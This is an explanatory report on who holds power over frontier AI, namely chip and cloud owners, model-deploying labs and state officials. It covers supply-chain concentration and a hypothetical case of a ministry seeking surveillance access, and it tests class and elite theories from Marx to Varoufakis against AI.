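# Who holds power over frontier AI: compute owners, deployers and state managers

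## What does it mean to hold power over frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, often on hardware that belongs to another firm. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them and occasionally order them to stop. Someone holds power over frontier AI if they can influence, even against other people's wishes, whether such a model gets built, who may use it and for what.

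Power over frontier AI belongs to the owners of the computing hardware, those who decide how models reach users, and the officials who run the state. How these groups relate to one another is disputed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal finds it still an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI. That framing treats business as one side, though the company that owns the chips and the company that makes the model are often different.

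### From the chip to the user

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. It depends on a long chain of suppliers, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives figures for that chain as of July 2026. Nvidia sells about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculating. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working unit. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, so a customer it refuses has no other supplier.

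States can also refuse to supply materials. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect the total, so the danger, as Akimitsu points out, is being unable to get the metal at all.

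Akimitsu compares the links with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of a market. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. ASML's market scores about 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100, against 1,410 for cloud computing and roughly 1,150 for the use of frontier models. The last two figures are weak stand-ins, because the cloud figure is based on revenue rather than AI chips, and the model figure comes from OpenRouter, a single service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Still, the gap is wide enough that better data would probably not close it, so the best-known AI companies face more competition than the lesser-known ones they depend on.

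The finished chips go into data centres, which need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Grid operators and local officials can delay them. According to Akimitsu's figures, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies with very large data-centre fleets. *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, uses the term for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. All of these except Meta run cloud businesses that rent out computing capacity. A cloud company can turn customers away, and it sets the price and length of the lease.

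Frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that develop frontier models, are among those that rent compute. A lab decides what to train, what to test for, and whether and how to release the model. It can keep the model in house, offer it to a chosen few, sell access to anyone who accepts its terms, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, so a lab that publishes them gives up most of its control over later use. Businesses and public agencies are at the end of the supply chain. They can decline to buy, and a large enough buyer can bargain over the terms.

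Describing the AI supply chain as a line simplifies it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Many of them play several roles. A cloud provider may also train models and sell applications, so it can supply a firm in one deal and buy from it in another. The paper's premise is that "dependencies create power", because whoever controls a scarce input can set terms for those who need it. But the map is based on public documents, so it omits private deals, which are the most important evidence for that premise.

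### Property, control and office

A compute owner is a company, fund or state that owns AI chips and data centres, whether it uses them itself or rents them out. Its power comes from ownership, which lets it stop others from using the machines.

In this report, a deployer is whoever decides how a model is released, to whom and on what terms, which is usually the lab. Deployers have power because they have operational control: they write the rules of use, run the filters and can close accounts. The EU's AI Act defines the word differently. Under *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market is the "provider", and a "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A hospital that runs a chatbot is therefore a deployer under the Act, but this report treats it as a customer. Yesiltuna (2026)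 traced the term through the drafting of the Act and found that an earlier version had said "user".

State managers are the elected and appointed officials who run the state apparatus. The term comes from a 1977 essay by the sociologist Fred Block, republished by Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block used it to describe officials as a group with its own position to protect, distinct from the capitalists whom Marxists often took them to serve. Their power comes from public office, which lets them command and forbid, grant licences, and spend public money as customers. Unlike the owner of a data centre, they lose all of this power when they leave their post.

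In frontier AI, one party often owns the hardware while another controls how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI, which credits rented chips to the cloud company and not to the lab. A company whose name is on a data centre may share ownership with outside investors through a joint venture, or lenders may hold the chips as collateral. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out access to Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's servers, but Anthropic largely sets the rules on use. AWS's licence list, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, names Anthropic as the seller, and customers have to accept Anthropic's terms.

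### Veto, direction and structural power

A veto is the power to stop something. The power to direct, which is much rarer, is the power to get something done that would otherwise not happen. ASML could eventually halt production of advanced chips, but it cannot dictate which requests a lab's model should refuse. Similarly, governments can ban a model quickly, but they cannot create a better one by decree because, as Segal notes, labs hold most of the knowledge needed to build it.

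Someone who holds a veto can gain some power to direct by offering to lift it in return for something. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Bove (2026) reports that the company restored worldwide access about two weeks later, after what the Commerce Secretary described as joint work to secure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

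People exercise the kinds of power described so far through deliberate acts, such as signing an order or closing an account. Structural power requires no such act, because it is influence that comes from other people's dependence on one's investment or services. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, give the standard reasoning, which goes back to the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In a capitalist economy, businesses decide where capital goes, so politicians have to heed them even if no business has lobbied or paid anyone. Block went further, arguing that officials need tax revenue and public support, both of which suffer when private investment falls, so investors collectively hold a veto over policy without any of them having to use it deliberately.

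Lindblom did not think this settled the matter in favour of business. According to *The Structural Power of Business*, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he held that the two sides bargain because governments have things business needs, above all policy decisions and legitimacy.

In Chile, President Bachelet took office in 2014 with a plan to tax the wealthy more heavily, businesses warned that investment would drop, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, uses this case to add a condition that writers on AI often omit: structural power works only if policymakers believe that the reform will hurt investment. Fairfield separates structural power from "instrumental" power, meaning lobbying, media access and friends in office, but finds that instrumental power strengthens structural power because officials are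 more likely to believe a warning from someone they know. The outcome is not fixed, since mass student protests had put the tax reform on the agenda despite opposition from business.

The government's dependence on private investment is easy to see in AI. Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to Segal, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. An official considering a strict rule has to wonder where that money would go. It is much harder to establish whether this worry changes what officials do, because there is no record of the bills that nobody dared to draft.

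### A ministry, a lab and a rented cloud

Suppose an interior ministry outside the United States wants to use Claude, on servers rented from AWS, to track people's movements and online contacts without their consent. The contracts that would apply are real. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids this kind of tracking and covers customers who reach the model through a cloud provider. To get access, the ministry fills in a form describing its intended use, and AWS treats the ministry's first request to the model as acceptance of Anthropic's licence. The table lists who could stop the project. Its entry for the cloud follows AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, though a government would probably negotiate less strict terms.

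| Who | By what means | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, Anthropic | Filters block single requests; staff can limit, suspend or end access | Filters act at once; the policy sets no notice period for suspension |
| The cloud owner, AWS | Suspends the account for a material breach, or ends the contract for any reason | Suspension immediately upon notice; 30 days' notice to end without cause |
| The US government | Orders the lab or the cloud company to cut off foreign customers | The same day, going by June 2026 |
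| The ministry's own state | A superior's order, a budget cut, a court ruling | Hours for an order, months or years for a court |
| Chip makers and the states that license their exports | Refuse to supply more chips | Months at least, since installed chips keep running |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the source for the speed of the American entry. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered only foreign nationals, but the company announced that evening that it had to switch off the two models for every customer to comply. The standard cloud contract makes such orders easy to carry out. AWS may end an agreement immediately if a government requests it or if its own relationship with a technology partner ends, and in either case it does not promise the usual thirty days for a departing customer to retrieve its data.

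A right to refuse is of little use to a company that does not know what its customer is doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could keep records and enforce AI rules for governments. They say a cloud company can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. It cannot check details such as what data went into training without access to the customer's code and data. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to run the service or obey the law. In the example, then, the cloud owner knows little beyond what the ministry has said about its plans. The lab can learn more, because its filters work on the requests themselves.

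On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services involved. Microsoft had relied on its own business records without opening the customer's files, and Smith thanked the newspaper for information the company could not have accessed itself. The suspension, which takes minutes to carry out, came fifty days after the story and might not have happened without the journalists' work.

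By then the unit had moved the data out of the country. It did so within days of the first article and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to sources in the *Guardian* report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Amazon did not comment. A cloud company can block a customer only if its competitors refuse that customer too. This is why Akimitsu's concentration figures matter here, since a buyer rejected by ASML has no competitor to turn to. The invented ministry could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips, where neither the lab nor the cloud company could stop it. Or it could ask for an exception, since Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

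The table assigns each refusal to a different party, but one company can hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, owns data centres, rents capacity to Anthropic and runs a frontier lab that competes with Anthropic. Cen and colleagues also point to circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third back in the first. If one group of people held the chips, the models and the public offices, the ministry would face one obstacle instead of five.

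Compute owners, deployers and state managers may be three separate groups that keep each other in check. They may be one group whose members hold different jobs. Or they may be allies who agree on some things, perhaps on building more data centres, and fight over others, such as who sets the limits on military use. To find out which, one has to look at who has actually refused whom and what they lost by refusing, because contracts and job titles cannot settle the question.

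## How do theories of class and elites sort the people at the top?

Theories of class and elites sort powerful people by what they own, what they control or what office they hold, so the same person can be classified differently under each. Some theorists would call the chief executive of a frontier lab a hired manager, others would call that executive a capitalist, and others would say that the power belongs to the post and passes to whoever fills it next. Most of these theories date from the age of railways, steelworks and the Cold War, so they need adjusting to fit an industry in which one company often rents another's computers.

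### Owners and the state

Karl Marx divided people into classes by their relation to the means of production, the land, buildings and machines that a society uses to make things. Capitalists own them and hire workers, who own none and have to sell their labour. The political theorist Nicos Poulantzas stressed in *The Problem of the Capitalist State* (1969) that motives play no part in this criterion. Some capitalists care little about profit, and many small shopkeepers who are not capitalists care about it a great deal. By that standard, someone who builds data centres because they believe in superintelligence is as much a capitalist as someone who builds them for the dividends.

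Poulantzas also separated legal title from what he called economic property, the real power over the means of production and what they produce. In his view, capital keeps this power even in a company run by salaried managers, who only exercise it on capital's behalf. The distinction matters in AI because a lab may direct chips that a cloud company legally owns. Recent writers on cloud capital have tried to fit this arrangement into Poulantzas's scheme.

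Few owners run ministries, so Marxists have to explain why the state would serve owners. In *The State in Capitalist Society*, Ralph Miliband (1969) looked for the answer in the backgrounds and connections of the people who run the state. Pluralists accepted that business, politics and administration each had an elite, but thought these elites were too divided to form a ruling class. Against this, Miliband argued that they all belonged to one class. He collected evidence from several countries that businessmen often held government posts. Top civil servants, judges and military officers mostly came from the same social classes as the businessmen and had personal ties to them.

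Poulantzas accepted the evidence that officials and capitalists share schools and friendships, but he thought these ties were a result of the state serving capital rather than the cause. He called the relation between the capitalist class and the state "an objective relation". In his view, the state's job is to hold a society together and keep its economy going, and in a capitalist economy that job favours capital whoever does it. He even held that the state serves capitalists best when they stay out of government, because officials can then more easily overrule one group of capitalists for the good of the rest. An export ban that costs a chip maker sales but keeps the rest of the American industry ahead would fit his theory.

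That flexibility is also the position's weakness. In *The Capitalist State*, his reply to the review, Miliband called it "structural super-determinism". He argued that if the system dictates what officials do, it makes no difference who governs, and a state run by fascists is the same as one run by constitutional democrats. Miliband recalled that the Communist International had reasoned this way before 1933 and had fatally underestimated what a Nazi victory would mean for German workers. He conceded that he should have said more about the limits the economy sets on officials, but insisted that their backgrounds and beliefs affect what they do within those limits.

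Miliband's method also has a gap, since a list of shared schools does not show that officials from other schools would have decided differently. Jessop's *Dialogue of the Deaf*, a later assessment of the debate, adds that Miliband defined the state by listing its institutions, from the government and the army to the courts and parliaments, without saying what makes them a state. To fill that gap, he gave the state an essential function, defending the dominant class, which assumes much of what he had set out to show. For AI, the dispute comes down to whether officials with careers in the industry treat it differently from officials without them, which one can at least try to find out.

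### Shareholders and managers

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that the owners of big companies no longer ran them. Means (1931) had already published the figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which covered the 200 largest American companies outside finance. These companies had nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. Means defined control as the actual power to choose a company's board of directors. By this definition, managers controlled 44% of the companies, which had 58% of the group's wealth. One person or a small group owned half or more of the stock in only 11% of them.

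The Pennsylvania Railroad shows how managers could control a company they did not own. Its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A shareholder with so little stock had no reason to attend the annual meeting and could either not vote or sign a proxy, a form that gave the vote to a committee chosen by management. That committee elected the board, so managers could in effect pick their own successors.

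A large minority shareholding could still be barely enough for control. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. The chairman refused and kept control of the company's proxy machinery, so Rockefeller had to write to the other shareholders at his own expense. He won the election of directors in early 1929 with 59% of all votes. Means doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have done it.

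Owners could also keep control by giving some shares more votes than others. At the utility company Cities Service, one firm paid a dollar each for a million special shares with a full vote, while an ordinary share carried a twentieth of a vote. That million dollars gave the firm practical control of about a billion dollars in assets. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. One person can therefore control a company with millions of shareholders, so anyone sorting the people behind AI has to look at their votes as well as their stakes.

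According to *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004), Berle and Means feared a small group of managers who answered neither to shareholders nor to the public. Many sociologists after the Second World War saw Berle and Means's findings as good news. They reasoned that the old ruling class had broken up, because the people who owned companies were no longer the people who controlled them. Ralf Dahrendorf called the result "post-capitalist" society.

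James Burnham, a philosopher who had recently broken with Trotskyism, expected managers to become the new ruling class. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he argued that owning something means controlling who gets access to it and taking a larger share of what it yields. He believed that plant managers, engineers and the heads of government agencies were acquiring both powers, and that the state would eventually own industry and be run by managers. He saw Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and, in a weaker form, Roosevelt's New Deal as steps toward this outcome.

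Burnham's forecasts went badly. He expected Germany to win the war, and private shareholders long outlived the New Deal. George Orwell complained in 1946 that Burnham kept predicting the continuation of whatever was happening at the time. His definition of ownership has held up better. A lab that rents all its chips but decides who may use its models controls access to those models, and Burnham considered control of access the more important of the two powers that make up ownership.

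The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin denied that owners had lost control. In a 1974 article, which he summarised the next year in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he called the separation of ownership and control a "pseudofact". By his count, Berle and Means had evidence to place only 22% of their 200 companies definitely under management control, and only 3.8% of the industrial ones. Mizruchi, who gives the first figure as 23%, explains that in nearly half the companies they had assigned to managers, Berle and Means had only failed to find a large shareholder. Means had acknowledged that he classified some companies on "street knowledge".

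Zeitlin thought the missing owners were hiding. A family can spread its shares among cousins, trusts, foundations and brokers until no single name looks important, so he wanted researchers to trace kinship before deciding that nobody was in charge. The political scientist Andrew Hacker replied in The New York Review of Books that finding the Mellon heirs' shares does not show that "all those nephews and cousins" meddle in the business. He added that banks and other lenders interfere far more.

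Later counts did not settle whether owners or managers control large American companies. Robert Larner found that in 1964 more than 80% of the 500 largest American manufacturers had no shareholder with over 10% of the stock. Zeitlin reworked the data and concluded, according to Mizruchi, that owners controlled at least 40% of Larner's companies. Cheffins and Bank (2009) surveyed the historical research in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and judged that the separation of ownership from control is still a reasonable starting point for American companies, though the pattern varies. Diamond (2023), writing in the *Socialist Register*, treats the idea of this separation as a form of capitalist ideology.

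Whether owners or managers control a company may matter less than both sides assumed. If managers had stopped serving owners, the companies they controlled should have made less profit. Mizruchi reports that Larner, in the most comprehensive study, found only a negligible difference. David James and Michael Soref studied which chief executives of large manufacturers lost their jobs in 1965. A fall in profits the year before was the best predictor, and whether owners or managers controlled the company made no significant difference. An AI executive with no controlling stake may likewise have to produce returns for whoever pays for the compute.

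When shareholders are scattered, someone other than the managers can also gain control. The journalist Lewis Corey argued in 1930 that the banker J. P. Morgan had dominated companies he did not own because their shareholders were too numerous to resist him. Morgan used loans, board seats and small blocks of stock. A lab that depends on a few companies for both money and chips is open to similar pressure, even if its founders keep their votes.

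### Officials and business confidence

Fred Block's 1977 essay, which gave this subject the term "state managers", criticised the view of many Marxists that the state had "relative autonomy", meaning that officials could act independently of the ruling class up to a point. Block argued that this view relied on capitalists who understood what capitalism as a whole needs and could restrain officials who went too far, and he doubted that there were enough of them. In the text that Jacobin republished, he proposed a division of labour in which capitalists look after their own profits and officials look after the social order because their jobs depend on it.

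In Block's account, officials depend on investment because they need revenue and public support. A company thinking of building a factory considers wages and the size of the market, but also whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether government agencies will interfere. Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence. He thought it short-sighted, since each investor considers only what politics will do to the market. Business confidence rose when Louis Bonaparte seized power in France in 1851, although his coup deprived the propertied classes of their own parliament.

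Block then described what happens to a left-wing government that attempts large reforms. Traders sell the currency as soon as the election result is known. Wages rise, companies raise prices to protect their profits, and money leaves the country. If the government responds by controlling prices, imports and foreign exchange, companies stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government loses office through an election or a coup. Block based this account partly on Salvador Allende's Chile. Nobody has to plan this sequence, because every investor is only protecting their own money. Block considered lobbying and campaign donations secondary, calling them "the icing on the cake of class rule".

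If investors can punish officials so reliably, why did states grow so much in the twentieth century? Block's explanation was that officials benefit from a larger state, which gives them more power and bigger budgets, and that pressure from workers gives them an opportunity to expand it. Officials tend to grant workers' demands in the form that annoys investors least and adds most to their own powers.

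The big expansions of state power came when the investors' veto failed. In a major war, the government controls the movement of capital, military orders replace private investment as the main driver of the economy, and a company that disrupts production looks unpatriotic. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so officials no longer fear losing more of it. In a 2020 epilogue for Jacobin, Block gave the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who could choose his neighbour Henry Morgenthau instead of a financier to run the Treasury and could take the dollar off gold. Roosevelt was also lucky that investors still thought the United States safer than anywhere else. As the economy recovers, investors regain their veto, and officials drop some of the new powers and keep those that business finds useful.

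The United States of 2026 resembles Block's wartime case only in that rivalry with China lets officials appeal to patriotism. Private investors still pay for most AI development and can take their money elsewhere, so his argument implies that officials have little room to impose costly rules. Block (1987) argues in *Revising State Theory* that big companies gladly accept subsidies, tax breaks and contracts but resist being told where and how much to invest. On this view, AI companies would welcome public money for data centres and fight any attempt to plan how many get built.

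The sociologist Theda Skocpol thought that Marxists tied the state too closely to class, even when they allowed officials some freedom. Miliband (1983), in *State Power and Class Interests*, quotes her complaint that they did not treat the state as a structure "with a logic and interests of its own". In her view, officials may pursue order at home or strength abroad against the wishes of the dominant class. But they may lack the means to succeed. Skocpol (1980) pointed out that the New Deal never achieved full economic recovery, its main goal, despite government intervention on a new scale. She put much of the blame on weak federal agencies. An AI regulator without engineers would have the same difficulty, even if it were free from business pressure.

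Block's theory can also explain away contrary cases too easily. When officials give way to business, one can credit business confidence, and when they do not, one can say that they were serving their own interests or that the times were exceptional. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which periods count as exceptional and by looking for evidence that officials worried about investment. The mechanism depends on that worry, as Fairfield's work on Chile suggests.

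### Command posts and networks

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills identified the powerful by their positions in the big organisations that give individuals their power, chiefly the state, the corporation and the army. He called the top positions in each "command posts". Whoever holds one can make decisions with huge consequences, and may affect events just as much by failing to decide. Mills refused to infer from great events that an all-powerful group must have caused them, or to believe powerful people when they said they had little power.

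Mills believed that these three hierarchies had grown together. Business leaders had entered government during the New Deal and dominated it by the Second World War, and the Cold War had given generals a permanent place beside them. He avoided the phrase "ruling class" because it assumes that people with economic power also rule politically, and he wanted to account for the independent power of soldiers and politicians. According to a summary of the book by the reference publisher EBSCO, members of his elite owed their standing mainly to merit and position rather than hereditary rank, but they married one another, sent their children to the same schools and shared an outlook.

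Fifty years later, the political scientist Alan Wolfe thought this picture was out of date. According to *The Power Elite at 50* (Dandaneau, 2006), he argued that global capitalism depended less on alliances with national elites, and that the military's shrinking share of the economy showed its decline as a centre of power. The argument about global business fits AI poorly, because a company that can lose its foreign customers in one evening through a government order has good reason to stay close to Washington.

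The political scientist Robert Dahl raised a more basic difficulty in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), which is that one can state the theory in a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden ones do, and if those do not rule either, that there may be others behind them. Dahl wanted anyone who claimed that an elite rules to define the group precisely and collect a fair sample of important decisions on which it disagreed with other groups. The claim holds only if the elite regularly got its way in those decisions. He also distinguished the potential for control from control itself, because a group with enormous resources may have little effect if its members cannot agree on how to use them.

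Dahl followed his own advice in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that mostly different people had influence in each field. The mayor was the main exception. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that this method covers only questions that come up for decision. People may have even more power if they can keep a question from coming up. AI bills that nobody dares to draft would be an example. Dahl's test is still useful, but a group can fail it and have power anyway.

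The sociologist William Domhoff describes the quarrel as one over method. In his account, Mills used the "positional" method, which looks at who holds the top posts. Floyd Hunter, who studied Atlanta, used the "reputational" method, which asks well-informed people who they think is powerful. Pluralists ridiculed both and, in the words of Domhoff's *Who Rules America?*, held up the study of decisions as the "gold standard". Domhoff suspects that Dahl used the question of method to avoid a disagreement about substance.

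Domhoff combines the approaches. He maps the people and money that connect large companies to foundations, think tanks, policy groups and government, and then follows policies through this network. He distinguishes four things the network does: winning favours for particular companies, developing general policies, helping to choose candidates and shaping public opinion. The Council on Foreign Relations is one of his standard examples of a policy group. Block doubted that capitalists can see beyond their own profits, but on Domhoff's account most of them do not have to if they pay experts to do it. The two men argued about this for about a decade. Domhoff also re-examined Dahl's New Haven case, and concluded from documents that business leaders had done much more to start the city's redevelopment than Dahl had thought.

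Networks are easy to overinterpret. In the same exchange in The New York Review of Books, Hacker calculated from Domhoff's figures that his ruling class had between one and two million members, about "one 'ruler' per block". Hacker also objected that lists of names and marriages show only that certain people know each other. That is harsh on Domhoff, who follows policies as well as people, but the objection applies to any chart of who in AI has worked with whom.

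### Tests for separate elites

These theories suggest four ways to check whether compute owners, deployers and state managers are separate elites.

Each group should have resources that the others cannot easily take away or replace. *'In all essentials wrong'?*, an article on Miliband's critique of pluralism, explains that positions matter because institutions give the people in certain posts the authority to decide how to use key resources. Chips, trained models and legal authority count as separate resources only if a lab can find another compute provider, or a cloud company another customer, before a dispute between them is over. A group that loses its resource as soon as another group objects is an agent of that other group.

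Distinct groups should also recruit their members separately. People who spend their whole careers in one hierarchy have reason to defend it. If the same people move between a cloud company, a lab and a government office, Mills and Miliband would see a sign of a single elite. Poulantzas and Block would give this little weight, because in their view the job determines the behaviour. Career paths alone are therefore weak evidence for or against a ruling class, though shared careers are stronger evidence for one if the people who share them also make similar decisions.

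Separate interests are harder to establish, because people can disagree about tactics while wanting the same thing. An interest belongs to a position if it would remain after the people holding that position changed. Any data centre owner wants to rent out machines at a high price, and any lab renting them wants a low one. Officials want to stay in office. A feud between two founders does not show whether their companies belong to different elites.

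Finally, each group should sometimes win against the others, which is Dahl's test. Someone must have lost something in the dispute, such as money, a contract or a legal power, because a refusal without any loss shows very little. The sample must also include disputes the group lost. Winning on one subject does not show that a group has power on other subjects. A lab may be able to refuse a military contract but have no say over chip exports.

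A group that has its own resources and interests and sometimes defeats the others, but shares its recruits with them, could be part of an alliance. If the groups share recruits and interests and never defeat one another, they are better described as one elite. The table shows what each theory predicts about conflicts over AI, simplified so that evidence could contradict the predictions.

| Theory | Who is on top | What to expect in conflicts over AI | What would count against it |
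|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ties, Miliband | Compute owners, and officials from the same circles | Officials side with owners, especially where they share careers and friends | Officials from the industry impose heavy costs on it |
| State structure, Poulantzas | Capital as a whole | Officials overrule single companies to protect the industry | Officials do lasting harm to the industry as a whole |
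| Managers, Means and Burnham | Executives of labs and cloud companies | Executives defy investors and keep their jobs | Investors remove executives or reverse their decisions |
| Hidden owners, Zeitlin | The largest shareholders and their families | Executives give way when big owners object | Executives repeatedly defy big owners without penalty |
| Business confidence, Block | Nobody rules, but investors hold a veto | Officials soften rules that threaten investment, except in war or depression | A costly rule survives for years in a boom |
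| State interests, Skocpol | Officials, where they have staff and expertise | Officials put security or order ahead of company profits | Officials with ample means drop their aims when companies object |
| Power elite, Mills | Heads of the big companies, the executive branch and the military | A few people at the top settle disputes quickly and in private | Long public fights end in serious losses for one side |
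| Pluralism, Dahl | No single group | Different groups win on different subjects | One group wins on nearly every subject |
| Class networks, Domhoff | Owners, organised through think tanks, foundations and donors | Proposals from these bodies become policy | Major laws pass against their united opposition |

A single conflict will rarely show which of these accounts is right. When officials made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, they put security ahead of a company's revenue, as Skocpol would expect. But access returned quickly, which Block could attribute to the cost of keeping a leading company out of its markets. Company and government worked together before access returned, which seems to fit Mills's account. A better test would be a rule that cost the whole industry a great deal and stayed in force through several years of heavy investment. Block would have trouble explaining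 such a rule, and so would Domhoff if the industry's policy groups had opposed it together, while Skocpol and Dahl could explain it easily.

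## How do current writers classify those who control AI?

Most current writers on AI and power study the same few companies but disagree about why those companies are powerful. Some see a new ruling class that lives off information or rent, and others see ordinary capitalists whose data centres have made them dependent on the state. A few have stopped using class as a category and instead study networks of people or the effects of single decisions. As a result, the head of a lab that rents all its chips can count as a ruler under one scheme and a dependent customer under another.

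### A new class, or capitalists as before

Well before the present AI boom, the media theorist McKenzie Wark argued in *A Hacker Manifesto* (2004) and *Capital Is Dead* (2019) that a new ruling class owns and controls information, whereas Marx's capitalists owned factories. Wark called it the vectoralist class, after the "vectors" that carry information, such as communication networks and logistics systems. Patents, copyrights and brands let this class charge for information. Below it are the hackers, Wark's word for people who produce new information, including scientists and artists, and who usually have to sign away the rights to it. In Wark's account, the state's main role is to make and enforce those rights.

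Wark's scheme suits a frontier lab, whose main possession is its model weights, but it suits the present contest between companies less well because so much of the money goes into physical things. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, point out that AI companies often publish improvements in model design and compete instead for the hardware to train and run the largest models. Wark also offered an interpretation rather than measurements, so little of it can be checked.

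In a 2026 essay for ZNetwork, the economist Yanis Varoufakis places the owners of "cloud capital" at the top. He defines cloud capital as networked machines that change what people do rather than make anything for sale. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa is one of his main examples. Users teach it their tastes and come to trust it as its advice improves. It then recommends a product and offers to order it, and Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price even though it did not make the product. Varoufakis calls this commission cloud rent and the people who collect it cloudalists. He calls users "cloud-serfs" because they improve the machines through their clicks and reviews without being paid.

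By this definition, much of the AI industry is not cloud capital. When Amazon rents out servers or OpenAI sells a subscription, Varoufakis counts this as selling an ordinary commodity, even if the same machines are also used to collect cloud rent elsewhere. He expects this ordinary business to shrink, because a cheap rival such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can wipe out the profit on subscriptions, while people will find it very hard to leave an assistant that has built up years of information about them. He predicts that companies that keep selling AI as a commodity will have to change or go out of business. He gives state managers with interests of their own only a small role, since he thinks the cloudalists are gathering industrial, financial and political power for themselves.

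Varoufakis supports the theory with a small model in which π is the rate of profit in the ordinary economy and ρ is the cloud rent that cloudalists collect per unit of spending. Each has a threshold, marked with a star. The positive constants α and β set the speed of change.

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

When cloud rents are above their threshold, capital moves out of ordinary production and the rate of profit there rises. Once that rate passes its own threshold, there is more cloud capital than the economy can support, and rents fall. The two rates rise and fall in a cycle, like predator and prey populations, and with fixed thresholds the cycle would never end. The collapse that Varoufakis predicts requires both thresholds to fall as cloud capital grows.

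None of the numbers in this model come from data. Varoufakis concedes that profits and rents are hard to separate in practice, so he cannot show that rents have overtaken profits. He replies that Adam Smith announced a new commercial society while Britain's feudal sector was still larger. That is a fair reason to name a system early, but someone who had chosen the wrong name could give the same reason.

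Many Marxists think "capitalist" is still the right name. Morozov, in *Critique of Neofeudal Reason*, observed that both socialists and free-market liberals had begun calling the new order feudal. He objected that Google invests heavily to produce search results, so one can treat it as "a regular capitalist firm". Varoufakis quotes this objection and answers that nobody buys a search result, so in Marx's terms it is not a commodity. His reply depends heavily on how one defines a commodity, because advertisers do pay Google for a place beside those results.

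Other critics look at why so much money is going into AI. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (2026) treats the boom as an expression of monopoly-finance capitalism. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, sees it as a response to crisis in an economy with too much capital and declining profits, rather than the start of a new way of producing things. According to Sansom (2026), in *Poor Circulation*, Alessandra Mularoni and Nick Dyer-Witheford also reject the idea of a system beyond capitalism. They trace the dominance of companies like Google and Meta to innovations in circulation, the part of the economy that brings goods to buyers.

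Varoufakis calls the choice of name "a matter of judgement, not calculation". The choice matters less for frontier AI than the heated debate suggests, because both sides regard chip rental and model subscriptions as capitalist trade. They would disagree about a lab that earned most of its income from commissions on what its assistant persuaded people to buy.

### Control over what others own

The economist Cecilia Rikap argues that the strongest companies control much that they do not own. Her book *The Rulers*, reviewed in Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, identifies the rulers as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together hold around 65% of the public cloud market. In her account, nearly all other companies have to pay them "intellectual rents" to compete.

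Rikap describes a knowledge gap between cloud companies and their customers in *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report for the think tank Common Wealth. An organisation that rents cloud software can use it but cannot look inside, so its own staff learn little about the technology. The cloud companies draw on data and knowledge that people all over the world helped to create. Public research can widen this gap. The US government's AI Action Plan encourages scientists to publish more datasets, which most helps the companies that already have the best models, but it does not ask those companies to publish their own data in return.

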